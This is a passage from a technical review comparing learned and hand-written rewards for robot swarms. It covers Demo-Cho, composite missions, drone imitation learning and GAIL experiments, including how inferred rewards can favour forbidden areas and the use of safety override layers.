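If rewards for foraging and for avoiding predators both fit, forward simulations can help to find an experiment that tells them apart. Changing how the food runs out might do this. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues' foragers grouped readily when a target emptied by one forager was still available to the others, but they needed a longer visual range to group when it was empty for everyone. If animals group only to avoid predators, this change should make little difference. Making the water murky would not tell the two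 rewards apart, because a shorter visual range weakened grouping in both simulations.

### Robot swarms designed by demonstration

For robot swarms, the choice between the two routes is practical. *Show me what you want* describes Demo-Cho, which infers an objective from pictures of where the robots should end up. For each of four missions, the researchers supplied five pictures of the desired final positions of 20 small wheeled robots. The features measured how close the robots were to coloured areas of the floor and to their nearest neighbours. Demo-Cho used the maximum-margin loop to find the weights for these features, and an existing design program, Chocolate, to build a controller for each candidate reward.

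| Mission | Intended result | What the learned reward mainly favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Homing | Robots in a black home area at the end | Being near the home area and, to a lesser extent, near other robots |
| Aggregation | Robots in a black area as early as possible | Being near that area |
| Shelter | Robots in a white shelter as early as possible | Being near the shelter and near other robots |
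| Coverage | Robots spread out, avoiding three black areas | Having some robots near each forbidden area |

In simulation, Demo-Cho did about as well as Chocolate and a neural-network method, both of which received the true objective. All three did worse on physical robots. But Demo-Cho used 500,000 simulation runs for each design, while the other methods used 10,000, and the researchers did not intend the comparison to be fair. They suggest two experts could each write an objective, one for designing the robots and the other for testing every method.

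In the coverage task, the reward strangely attracts robots to the forbidden black areas they should avoid. This is probably because these areas lie in different parts of the arena, so keeping a few robots near each one spreads the swarm out. The behaviour was mostly satisfactory, but reusing this reward in another arena could be dangerous if the black areas were real hazards.

Szpirer, Garzón Ramos and Birattari (2024), in *Automatic design of robot swarms that perform composite missions*, extended the approach to sequences of two missions. With one version of their method, robots got trapped inside a circle during the first mission because they could not perceive the walls from there. A picture of the final arrangement does not show whether the robots can sense what they need for their next task.

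Agunloye, Ramchurn and Soorati (2024), in *Learning to Imitate Spatial Organization in Multi-robot Systems*, worked from full trajectories of three simulated drones that gathered together, found home positions or avoided inactive drones. They converted every position into distances between a drone and the other objects, then trained the learners with a discriminator for each drone. The learners imitated the demonstrators more closely than behavioural cloning or PS-AIRL did from familiar starting positions, but they did not reliably avoid the inactive drones from new ones.

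Agunloye and colleagues describe the distances as explainable interactions between the drones. The distances make the learners' inputs easy to understand, but the researchers chose them by hand instead of using the method to find which interactions matter. The demonstrators had also trained on hand-written rewards, for 100,000 episodes per task. Anyone who already has such a reward and only wants working robots has little reason to imitate the demonstrators.

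Kraus and Kuckling (2026), in *Generative adversarial imitation learning for robot swarms*, describe a bootstrapping paradox in which imitation learning needs a good policy to imitate, but is unnecessary if one already exists. They instead had a person provide demonstrations by giving high-level commands to three simulated robots. In six missions, they compared these demonstrations with policies trained on hand-written rewards, then trained imitators on both.

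The person foraged much better than the trained policies, usually scoring over 150, while no run of those policies reached 100. But the imitators learned only to move quickly at random, whichever demonstrations they copied. The person could see the whole arena and set waypoints, whereas each robot sensed only the floor beneath it, nearby robots and collisions. In another mission, the person gathered the robots quickly and then left them standing, and the imitators mostly learned to stand still. When the task was to hold a set speed, imitation made the robots perform worse than before training.

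Hand-written rewards also had problems. Robots rewarded for speed drove in tight circles, which scores highly but would be useless for a patrol. Agunloye and colleagues tried a smoother reward for avoiding the inactive drones, but it did not produce good demonstrators.

Writing the reward by hand usually takes less effort if a simulator can measure the desired result directly, such as the number of robots in an area, and training on that measure works. Mistakes in a handwritten reward are also easier to find. As printed, Kraus and Kuckling's formula for holding a set speed rewards robots for missing it. This is presumably a misprint, since the trained robots held the speed well. A reader can spot the mistake in a one-line formula, but it would be much harder to see inside a neural network. Demonstrations are more useful if a person can easily show the desired arrangement but can't easily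 score it, provided that the robots can sense enough to copy it.

Hand-written rules are better for setting safety limits. Good demonstrations contain few collisions, so they provide little evidence of how bad a collision would be, and Demo-Cho's coverage reward shows that an inferred objective can favour being near a forbidden area. When Kraus and Kuckling moved their policies to physical robots, they added a protection layer that overrode the learned policy whenever a collision seemed likely. This layer made some robots slow down or stop further apart than in simulation, and they think the policies would have transferred better if the simulator had included it.
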